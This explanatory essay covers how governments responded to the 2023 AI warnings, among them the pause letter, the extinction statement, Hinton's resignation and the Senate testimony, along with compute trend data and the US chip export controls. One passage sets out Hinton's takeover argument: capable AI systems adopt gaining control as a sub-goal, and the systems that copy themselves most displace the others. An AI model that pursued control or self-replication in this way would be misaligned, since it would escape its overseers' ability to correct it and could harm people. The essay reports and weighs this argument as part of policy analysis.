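# How governments responded to AI scientists' warnings in 2023

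## The 2023 warnings and the events around them

Between March and July 2023, several leading artificial intelligence (AI) scientists warned the public and governments that the technology they had helped create could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. They gave these warnings in an open letter, a resignation, a one-sentence statement and testimony to the US Senate, and used almost no charts. Governments still acted quickly. By the end of the year, the US president had signed an executive order on AI, and Britain had hosted an international summit on the dangers of the most capable systems.

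Large language models prompted the alarm. These programs learn from enormous collections of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions, draft letters or write computer code. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on one of these models. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a research preview, let anyone use it free of charge, and admitted that its answers were sometimes plausible nonsense. ChatGPT was immediately popular and, according to Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*, it started a race among the large technology companies. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The company reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the test for would-be American lawyers, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had scored around the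 bottom 10 per cent. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until that February, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* that AI was "no longer abstract".

### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Three scientists stood out among the many people who signed or spoke. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks, mathematical models loosely patterned on the brain, since he was a graduate student at Edinburgh in 1972. He is known partly for his research on back-propagation, the procedure by which a network traces an error back through its connections and adjusts each of them to make the error smaller. Google bought his small company for $44 million in 2013, according to Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*. He worked at Google until May 2023, when he left at age 75, saying that he wanted to discuss the dangers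 of AI without having to weigh the effect on Google's business. He had long thought computer models were weaker than the brain, but in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023) he said, "I have suddenly switched my views".

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded Mila, one of the largest academic institutes for deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). He, Hinton and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) ranks Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Bengio had already worked with officials as co-chair of the Canadian government's advisory council on AI, and he had contributed to the Montreal Declaration, an early set of principles for developing AI responsibly.

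Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, and much of the profession had learned the subject from it. Unlike the others, he had not recently changed his mind. In his written testimony to the Senate, which his research centre published (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*), he described working in the field for more than 40 years and spending about the last ten on the problem of control, which is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

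Their standing mattered because officials had little else to go on. Nobody could point to a past disaster of the kind the scientists feared, and few ministers or senators could judge the technical argument for themselves. The three had built the methods, and by May none of them worked for a company that sold those methods. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut senator who chaired the July hearing, introduced Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI", according to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Hinton's resignation also looked like a costly signal, an act that people believe partly because the person gives something up to do it. His sacrifice is easy to overstate, though, because he also gave his age as a reason for leaving, as Brown records in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton had not yet won the Nobel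 Prize in 2023, though Fortune (2026) could describe him as a laureate when it reported his warnings three years later.

Being skilled at building neural networks does not make someone skilled at forecasting, let alone government, and Hinton himself said, "I'm not a policy guy". The scientists also disagreed, so officials who wanted to follow their advice had to choose which scientists to follow. LeCun was more optimistic than his fellow prize-winners, and no leader from Meta signed the extinction statement in May. Bengio told the Senate that all three prize-winners now expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades, so they seem to have disagreed less about the pace of progress than about its dangers. Other critics, such as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, wanted more attention given to the harms that existing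 systems were already causing and to the people affected.

### The sequence of events

The warnings and the official actions ran together over about seven months, with the two product releases just before them.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit organisation, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This is the pause letter.
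- 17 April: twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the European Union's AI Act replied to the pause letter with one of their own.
- 1 May: Hinton's departure from Google became public.
- 4 May: the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, a smaller AI company, attended a meeting at the White House.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee.
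- 24 May: Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed this extinction statement.
- 21 July: seven AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on safety.
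- 25 July: Bengio testified to the same Senate subcommittee, alongside Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.
- 30 October: President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI.
- 1–2 November: Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The pause letter is dated 22 March, but Fortune (2023) did not report it until 29 March, so reactions to it are better counted from the end of the month. Fortune counted just over 1,100 signatures at that point; the total later passed 31,000. The extinction statement came after both the White House meeting and Sunak's, so it cannot have prompted either. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued on the day, Sunak and the executives discussed "existential threats" six days before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. Every warning came after the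 release of ChatGPT, which officials could try for themselves, so the order of events alone cannot show what prompted governments to act.

### Qualitative warnings and trend data

A qualitative warning is a claim of danger based on expert judgment, argument or analogy rather than on a displayed series of measurements. Trend data are repeated measurements of AI over time, such as the scores of successive models on a test, usually shown as a chart. A qualitative warning can still contain numbers. When a scientist says that human-level AI may be five years away, the figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check against a record.

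By 2023 AI systems had become far more capable, largely because their builders were training them with far more computing power and data. In July, Bengio (2023) told senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that the scientific method behind the new systems was not revolutionary in itself, but that the leap in ability from applying it at large scale was "unexpected and concerning" to him and many others. He had once thought human-level AI was between a few decades and a century away, and had since cut that estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades.

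Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) had supplied that figure seventeen months earlier in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. They estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. Their main chart plots these totals against publication dates from 1952 to 2022. Equal steps up its logarithmic vertical axis multiply compute by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. If the line's slope is *s* powers of ten a year, compute doubles every 0.30/*s* years, because 0.30 is the base-ten logarithm of 2. Before 2010 the slope was about 0.2, and compute doubled roughly every 20 months. After 2010 it was about 0.6, and the doubling time fell to roughly six months. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 50 or 60, and the second by about a million.

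The line is less exact than it looks. Sevilla and colleagues treated very large models from late 2015 onward as a separate group, which started far above the rest and whose compute doubled about every ten months. But the group had only 16 models, and the plausible range for the doubling time ran from under eight months to more than seventeen. They chose the group's members by eye and said openly that the data could be read in other ways. The general direction has held up well. In a November 2026 update, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, estimated that training compute for the leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

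A curve of training compute gives reason for alarm only if a reader also infers what abilities the compute will produce and what harm those abilities could do. Compute is an input, and Sevilla and colleagues use it only as a measurable stand-in for progress. Even OpenAI found the first inference hard. Its engineers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, but the company acknowledged that some abilities remained difficult to foresee. Bengio made both inferences for his listeners, who had to rely on his judgment.

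The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's training compute, citing competition and safety. Anyone who wanted to place GPT-4, which the pause letter had used as its limit, on the chart therefore had to rely on an outside estimate.

### Four grades of response

Government responses to a warning can be divided into four grades by weight. The lightest is attention, when officials spend time on the subject, for example by calling a hearing or meeting company heads. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the process by which officials come to see an issue as needing their attention. Endorsement goes further, because an official publicly adopts the warning as the government's own view. An institution is a body with staff, money and a task, such as an office that tests new models. A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce.

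A government can stop at a meeting, an endorsement, an institution or a binding rule, because each requires something different. A meeting takes an afternoon and commits nobody. An endorsement is only a statement, which a successor can drop. An institution needs a budget and staff, though a head of government can often arrange these without a vote, and no company has to change what it does. A binding rule is harder because it requires legal authority, a definition precise enough for a company to tell whether the rule covers its model, and usually a majority in a legislature. An open letter can refer to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but a regulator would have to specify how to measure that.

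Several government responses in 2023 involved attention or promises but no binding rules. The seven companies' promises in July somewhat resembled rules, but at a Senate hearing four days later Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable." Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, complained at the same hearing that the Senate talked a great deal about the big technology companies but never brought serious legislation to a vote. He and Blumenthal had introduced an AI bill a few weeks before, but a bill counts only as attention until Congress passes it.

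Governments also do not always move through the grades in order. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), twelve Members of the European Parliament disagreed with "some of" the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but said they were determined to write rules for the most powerful models. They were aiming at the fourth grade without having fully accepted the second, and they could do so because they were already working on the AI Act. Britain already had a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million when Sunak met the executives, before the extinction statement was published. Part of the taskforce's purpose was to build up Britain's own AI capability, so not all of the money was a response to fears about safety.

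In February 2022, thirteen months before the pause letter, Sevilla and colleagues published a curve showing that the computing power behind AI was doubling about every six months. They named policy among the fields with a stake in predicting progress, and anyone in government could have read their findings. The scientists who spoke up in 2023 presented no such curve to the public, but heads of government were soon discussing extinction. The effect of the warnings beyond that of the trend data may differ from one grade to the next, since a sentence that wins a prime minister's attention may be of little use to the person drafting a legal threshold. It also depends on what governments would have done in 2023 if ChatGPT had appeared and the scientists had kept quiet.

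## What the warnings said and how little they measured

### The pause letter

Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the roughly 600-word pause letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits that work on AI. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

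The letter's argument has three premises. The first is that AI systems that can compete with human intelligence may pose profound risks to society. The second, taken from an earlier set of guidelines called the Asilomar AI Principles, is that a change as large as advanced AI could bring deserves planning and resources to match. The third is that nobody was doing that planning, because the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. The letter concludes that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. This would reverse the usual burden of proof for software, which companies can normally release unless somebody shows that it does harm.

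Four questions to the reader come before that conclusion. They cover machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. A reader who worried only about propaganda could answer no to all four as easily as one who feared extinction.

The letter requested a narrow six-month pause, covering only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Laboratories were to start it immediately, in public and in a way that outsiders could verify. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also listed longer-term work for governments, which legislators could use even if they thought the pause was hopeless. The list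 included new regulators, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The letter contains no charts or data series. The only figures in its main text are the six months of the proposed pause and the 4 in GPT-4. It describes trends only in words, saying that laboratories were building "ever more powerful" systems that were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

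In the footnotes, the Future of Life Institute listed twelve books and papers to support the claim of profound risk, including Russell's book on control and a paper on the dangers of language models by the linguist Emily Bender and others. It cited two studies of GPT-4, one of them OpenAI's technical report, to support the claim that AI could now compete with people. The report contains real measurements, such as exam scores, but they mostly describe a single model at a single moment. The footnotes do not include the compute curve that Sevilla and colleagues had published a year earlier.

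The drafters quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers should at some point agree to limit how fast their use of compute grows, and replied that the point had come. When critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute answered that total training compute was a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could cover any training run above some threshold, but it did not propose a figure.

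The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures, but the total is rough. In May 2023, Brown reported more than 27,000, while two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put the count above 50,000. Pranksters also added false names after the letter leaked early, and the institute vouched only for the signatories at the top of the list. Bengio's signature is certain because his own institute, Mila, announced it in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

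### Why experts signed it

Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wanted to know what the expert signatures meant. For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper, they emailed 143 early signatories and asked for an interview or answers to a form. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

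The signatories wanted to get somebody's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was aiming at regulators, who he said would make a difference where a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, of the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when their competitors were not. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Their fears also varied, and many cared more about misinformation, lost jobs or the power of a few companies than about extinction. But they shared a belief that development was moving too fast and that some significant regulation was necessary.

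The sample is small and skewed. About one in four of the people the students emailed replied. The students wrote to extra signatories at MIT because they expected more replies there, and they left out experts who had refused to sign. The study therefore can't show what share of all the signatories doubted the text, but it does show that some eminent people signed claims they rejected. An official would have been wrong to read the list as a thousand separate forecasts of catastrophe, but it was fairly reliable evidence that experts wanted regulation.

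The signatories were right about the pause. A year later, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre 2024), a review for the institute, said that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety asked its signatories to accept much less. Its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

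The comparison is about priority. Signatories only had to think that the danger from AI belonged on the same list as pandemics, not that AI was as likely as a virus to kill millions of people. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign, because the loss would be total, and so could someone who put it at 50 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from the signatures how large the signatories thought the risk was.

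The statement also gives no date, no explanation of how extinction would happen and no remedy. "Mitigating" could mean anything from research grants to a ban. A professor of AI complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that such wording was bound to cause alarm and should be more specific.

Hinton had described one possible route to disaster a few weeks earlier in *The godfather of AI*, an interview with Lazarus (2023). He argued that people will let AI systems set their own sub-goals because that makes the systems more efficient. More control makes almost any goal easier to reach, so a capable system will soon adopt control as a sub-goal. If several such systems exist, the one that makes the most copies of itself will displace the others, as a more infectious strain of a virus does, and being kind to humans may not help it win. This argument relies on an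 analogy and on reasoning about what would be useful to a machine. Hinton had changed his mind because a Google model could explain why a joke was funny, which was evidence of intelligence but did not show a system seeking power.

The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message. A short text could unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and what to do about them. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

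The center's preamble stated a related aim, to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Knowledge is common in this sense when each person has it, knows that the others have it, and knows that they know this too. A researcher who privately fears extinction may stay silent if she thinks her colleagues would laugh. A public list removes that reason for silence even if it adds no new information about AI.

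Extending the comparison, Hendrycks said in the press release that pandemics had not been on the public's radar before COVID-19, so it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He also noted that countries had managed to cooperate to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The press release does include a statistic, but it measures public opinion rather than AI: 61 per cent of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future.

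More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. Besides the scientists, they included the chief executives of three competing companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose noted that few people from the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter. Professors at Chinese universities, a former UN disarmament chief, a climate scientist, a former president of Estonia and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, also signed. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the problem of false names.

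### Hinton's reasons for leaving Google

Hinton gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving Google. His age made the technical work harder, because he could no longer easily keep all the details in his head. He wanted to tell the public how responsibly Google had behaved, and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He also wanted "to be able to say what I believe", because he had noticed that people who work for an organisation censor themselves even when nobody asks them to.

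Geoffrey Hinton denied that he had left Google to criticise it. In a tweet that CNN reported, he said he had left so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". He was blunter about his position as an employee in an interview that The Christian Science Monitor quoted: "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

Whether his resignation was a costly signal depends on what he gave up. The loss may be political, reputational or monetary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A sender can tie their own hands with a public commitment, or sink a cost by accepting the loss at the start. A resignation most resembles a sunk cost.

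A cost makes a signal informative only if a sincere person is more willing to pay it than an insincere one. Bayes' rule makes this exact. An observer should multiply the odds that a scientist is truly alarmed by the ratio

P(he leaves | he is alarmed) / P(he leaves | he is not alarmed).

Suppose an alarmed scientist had a 60 per cent chance of resigning and an unworried one had a 5 per cent chance (both figures are invented). A resignation would then be 12 times as likely from the alarmed scientist, which would make it strong evidence of alarm. If the scientist was about to retire regardless of his beliefs, both probabilities would be close to 100 per cent and their ratio close to 1, so the resignation on its own would be almost no evidence of alarm.

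Hinton seems to have been close to the second case. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and "was leaving Google anyway", though he chose the timing so that he could speak freely to The New York Times. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reports that he had divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto, so he was not giving up a full-time career.

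His departure was therefore weak evidence of how strongly he believed his warning, though it may have looked like strong evidence in May 2023. He mentioned his age at the time, but most headlines were about a pioneer who had quit to sound the alarm, and he didn't say that he had always planned to retire until more than two years later. Leaving did make him more credible, however little he sacrificed, because Google no longer paid him. He also risked some of his reputation by publicly reversing himself, having said in a 2021 speech that robots taking over was "a very long way off".

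### Numbers without measurements

Hinton gave numbers but no charts. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but in May 2023 he told Lazarus that they might be 20 years away, or five. Nobody can test a personal estimate the way they can test a compute curve, by removing some of the points and recalculating the doubling time. The change in his estimate is still informative, because it shows that a man who knew the field well had been surprised.

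Hinton's estimate of the danger was weaker still. When Lazarus asked how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, Hinton said he did not want to give a number. When pressed, he gave what he called a "very sloppy" summary of Pascal, which was that if there are two alternatives and you understand very little about them, you should say 50 per cent. The figure reflects his ignorance of the odds, and it changes with the number of alternatives. If the outcomes are extinction, survival under the control of machines and survival in freedom, the same rule gives each a third. Romero (2023), in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, complained that journalists were missing that Hinton was worried because he did not know what would happen.

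Other claims described a trend without giving any number. "Given the rate of progress, we expect things to get better quite fast," Hinton said in an interview reported by Fortune (2023). He was extrapolating from a trend, but he did not give the rate or specify a measure of progress. "Faster than expected" is harder to check because it compares progress with an earlier expectation, and few people write their expectations down, though Hinton's are on record in a 2021 speech.

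He has continued to make similar forecasts. In December 2025 he told Zhao that superintelligent AI would arrive even sooner than he had expected. In June 2026 Fortune reported his prediction that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. Other people can at least check that prediction, because it includes a specific ability and a deadline.

### Why the warnings may have carried weight

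If the warnings measured so little, their force must have come from something else. It may have come from the speakers' authority, agreement among rivals, personal sacrifice and a familiar comparison. These are hypotheses, but the three main warnings combined them differently, which allows a rough test.

| Warning | Authority | Agreement among rivals | Personal cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
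| Pause letter | Bengio, Russell and other experts | Few signatures from leading laboratories | Small for most signatories | Human cloning and risky virus research, in a footnote |
| Hinton's departure | Hinton alone | None | Some, but less than it seemed | Aliens landing on Earth |
| Extinction statement | Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others | Heads of three competing companies | Very small | Pandemics and nuclear war |

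Authority is the obvious candidate. Romero pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had been making similar warnings for far longer, commanded much less respect than Hinton. But at least one earlier warning from eminent people led no government to call a summit, which counts against this explanation. According to Brookings, a Washington research organisation, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, together with Russell, warned in 2014 that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Hawking was not an AI researcher, though, and in 2014 nobody could try ChatGPT. Authority also doesn't explain why officials would believe Hinton and Bengio over LeCun, who had won the same prize for the same work.

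Agreement could settle that question, since an official who cannot judge an argument can still notice when competitors who disagree about much else endorse the same sentence. This explanation would be weaker if officials had responded just as strongly to warnings that the company heads did not join. The pause letter is a partial counterexample, because members of the European Parliament responded to it within a month even though few people from the leading laboratories had signed it.

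Personal sacrifice does not seem to have been the main source of scientists' influence. Unlike Hinton, Bengio kept his post, and the Senate still invited him to testify. Experiments also cast doubt on how well sacrifice persuades. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran three controlled experiments in which some participants could sink a cost to show their resolve. Those with high resolve were more likely to do so, but receivers did not give way as the senders expected. Quek was studying international conflict, where the receiver is an opponent with reasons to resist, so the result may not fully apply to a scientist advising a government.

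The 30 May statement compared the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, for which governments already had treaties and agencies. If the comparison influenced officials, they should have repeated it. Evidence that they took up the danger before 30 May, or described it in other terms, would count against that influence. Altman and two colleagues had already drawn on the nuclear comparison a week earlier, when they proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The institute behind the pause letter had chosen different precedents, including a halt that biologists called to some genetic experiments in the 1970s. In those cases scientists stopped their work, whereas governments have mostly managed nuclear weapons and pandemics without eliminating either. This difference may have made the statement's comparison easier for ministers to accept.

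Critics suspected that the company heads had signed out of self-interest. Columbia Journalism Review described the charge that they were exaggerating the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. Bender, whose paper the pause letter had cited, mocked them on Twitter for shouting about a monster to distract people from their own practices.

Defenders of the statement can point to the signatories who had no AI company to promote, such as climate scientists and scholars of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks's group had also shown the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it reached the big laboratories. And people who build a dangerous technology sometimes warn about it sincerely, as veterans of the Manhattan Project did when they founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945.

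This reply works well for the scientists and less well for the executives. Signing the extinction statement committed a chief executive to very little, because it named no remedy that anyone could later hold him to. Following the pause letter would have stopped his company's work on its next model for six months, and few people from the leading laboratories signed it. Altman went further by supporting government licences for makers of the largest models. A licence would have bound OpenAI, but an established company can usually meet such requirements more easily than a new competitor. An official could therefore reasonably accept the scientists' warning and still distrust the executives' advice about what to do.

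## What measured trends had achieved before 2023

Researchers had been publishing measurements of AI's growth for almost five years when the pause letter appeared. Governments seldom treated those measurements as a reason to worry about safety. But in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the United States acted on similar evidence for another purpose, moving to cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. Several of the officials who planned this believed that computing power would largely decide how good AI became.

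### The published measurements

In May 2018 Dario Amodei, who would later run Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known systems. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the observation that transistor counts on chips double about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

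OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a fuller version of the same post, explains the method. Where a research paper described a system in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of training, and usually assumed that the chips had run at about a third of their top speed. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, trained for five or six days on two graphics chips. The two methods gave nearly the same answer for it, 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is roughly a hundred billion billion operations.)

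The estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size would change the doubling time only modestly. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings. If the first estimate were three times too high and the last three times too low, or the reverse, the total increase would be off by a factor of nine, or about three doublings. The doubling time would still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

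The choice of systems and dates mattered more. OpenAI at first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month version of Moore's law, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded. Its later correction to these figures was trivial. Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) raised a more serious challenge, arguing that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. At the old rate, the compute used in the largest training run should have doubled about ten times between 2018 and 2021, a thousandfold increase. Lyzhov found less than one doubling. GPT-3, the most demanding model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017.

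Sevilla and colleagues blamed the disagreement on small samples and on the assumption that all the models followed a single trend. Counting their figures, an official who followed the subject closely would have read four different doubling times for compute within four years: 3.4 months, six months, ten months (for the very largest models) and more than two years. CSET's *AI and Compute*, written for policy readers in 2022, used the 3.4-month figure and, as Sevilla and colleagues summarise it, concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering problems made that rate unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun. An official could reasonably have taken that as a reason to worry less.

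Scaling laws relate the compute used to train a model to the model's performance. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss, or prediction error, fell smoothly as compute rose. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. If compute doubles every six months, an increase of that size takes about ten years. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that a smaller model trained on more text would do better for the same compute. They also confirmed that performance improved predictably with scale. A scaling law is fitted to models of different sizes, not to results from different dates, so using it to forecast progress also requires a guess about how much compute companies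 will buy.

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, compiled many measures, including counts of research papers and scores on standard tests. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), a proposal to governments by Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, cited the Index's finding that computer vision accounted for 31.7 per cent of AI preprints (papers posted before peer review) in 2020. Such a figure shows where researchers are putting their effort, but not what the resulting systems can do.

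### Readers in government

Whittlestone and Clark concluded that governments did not yet systematically use measurements to govern AI. Officials usually learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard. They proposed that governments employ people to measure AI continuously, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. These staff would test products for bias, follow scores on research benchmarks and estimate the computing power and money that went into large models. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that otherwise new products would take policymakers by surprise, as ChatGPT did fifteen months later, and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

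These advocates of measurement suggested that a government could use the compute curve to see what research had become too expensive for universities, and to compare its industry with its rivals'. Even they did not present the curve mainly as an alarm. Early warning of danger came last in their list of six uses, after checking that products obeyed the law, ranking products, improving impact assessments, comparing countries and directing research money.

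The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was closer to government. Congress had asked it to study competitiveness, military risk, ethics and other subjects, and Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members, according to NSCAI. The commission reported in March 2021, and its *Final Report Executive Summary* said that the government was not organising or investing to win a technology competition against "a committed competitor". The commission asked for $40 billion to expand AI research, which it called a "modest down payment", and a large tax credit for chipmakers, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of its rivals in microelectronics, because it regarded leadership in chips as critical to leadership in AI. Someone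 worried about China would draw the same lesson from trends in computing power, but someone worried about loss of control might draw nearly the opposite one, since cheaper and more plentiful chips make larger training runs easier.

Britain had come closer to addressing AI safety. Its National AI Strategy of September 2021 said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as capable as people at almost any intellectual task) whose aims did not match those of humans. This mild endorsement of the concern came eighteen months before the pause letter, but it included no measurements and committed nobody to any action. In the white paper on AI regulation published on 29 March 2023, ministers proposed no new regulator or law for the time being and asked existing regulators to apply five general principles. Fortune reported the pause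 letter on the same day, so the white paper is a fair guide to what the British government intended before the scientists' warnings, though its policy changed within months.

### The chip export controls of October 2022

The export controls are the best evidence that measured trends had influenced a government's policy. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a binding rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, began to take effect on 7 October 2022, five months before the pause letter. It required exporters to get a licence before sending China advanced computing chips, computers that contained them or some of the machines used to make them. For most chip applications, the bureau would refuse the licence by default. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington research organisation CSIS, called the policy "a genuine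 landmark in U.S.-China relations".

The official reasons were military and humanitarian. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. It also mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. In explaining its reasons, the bureau did not cite figures on the growth of training compute or discuss the danger that people might lose control of AI.

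Officials who planned the policy have since described the scaling laws as a further reason for it. Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, that the 2020 paper on scaling laws was probably the "strongest technical signal". It "put real math behind the intuition" that computing power mattered, and GPT-3 offered more evidence a few months later. Chris McGuire, who served on the National Security Council, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that in 2021 and 2022 he and his colleagues had a theory that the scaling laws would hold, so AI would improve exponentially and chips would become far more important. Some were completely convinced, while McGuire thought it a strong possibility but "not at all a guarantee".

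These recollections come from people defending a policy after their prediction about AI had come true, and they have reason to stress their foresight. Their earlier writing is more persuasive. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, which draws on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts, reports that four of the officials had crossed paths at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, before they joined the White House. Tarun Chhabra recommended coordinated limits on AI chip exports in a February 2020 report. Saif Khan argued for controls on chipmaking equipment that April. In August, Buchanan identified computing power as a key input to AI and warned that the United States was running out of time to restrict China's access to it. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, also sat on the NSCAI.

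Other motives would have led to some restrictions anyway. The Trump administration had already cut off the Chinese company Huawei from chips made with American technology, without relying on any theory about the future of AI. Some officials who spoke to WIRED had AGI in mind, while others were thinking of cyberattacks, biological weapons, or a Chinese supercomputer that had reportedly helped develop hypersonic missiles. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls made sense even without a belief in AGI, and that the Biden administration had justified them publicly by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking.

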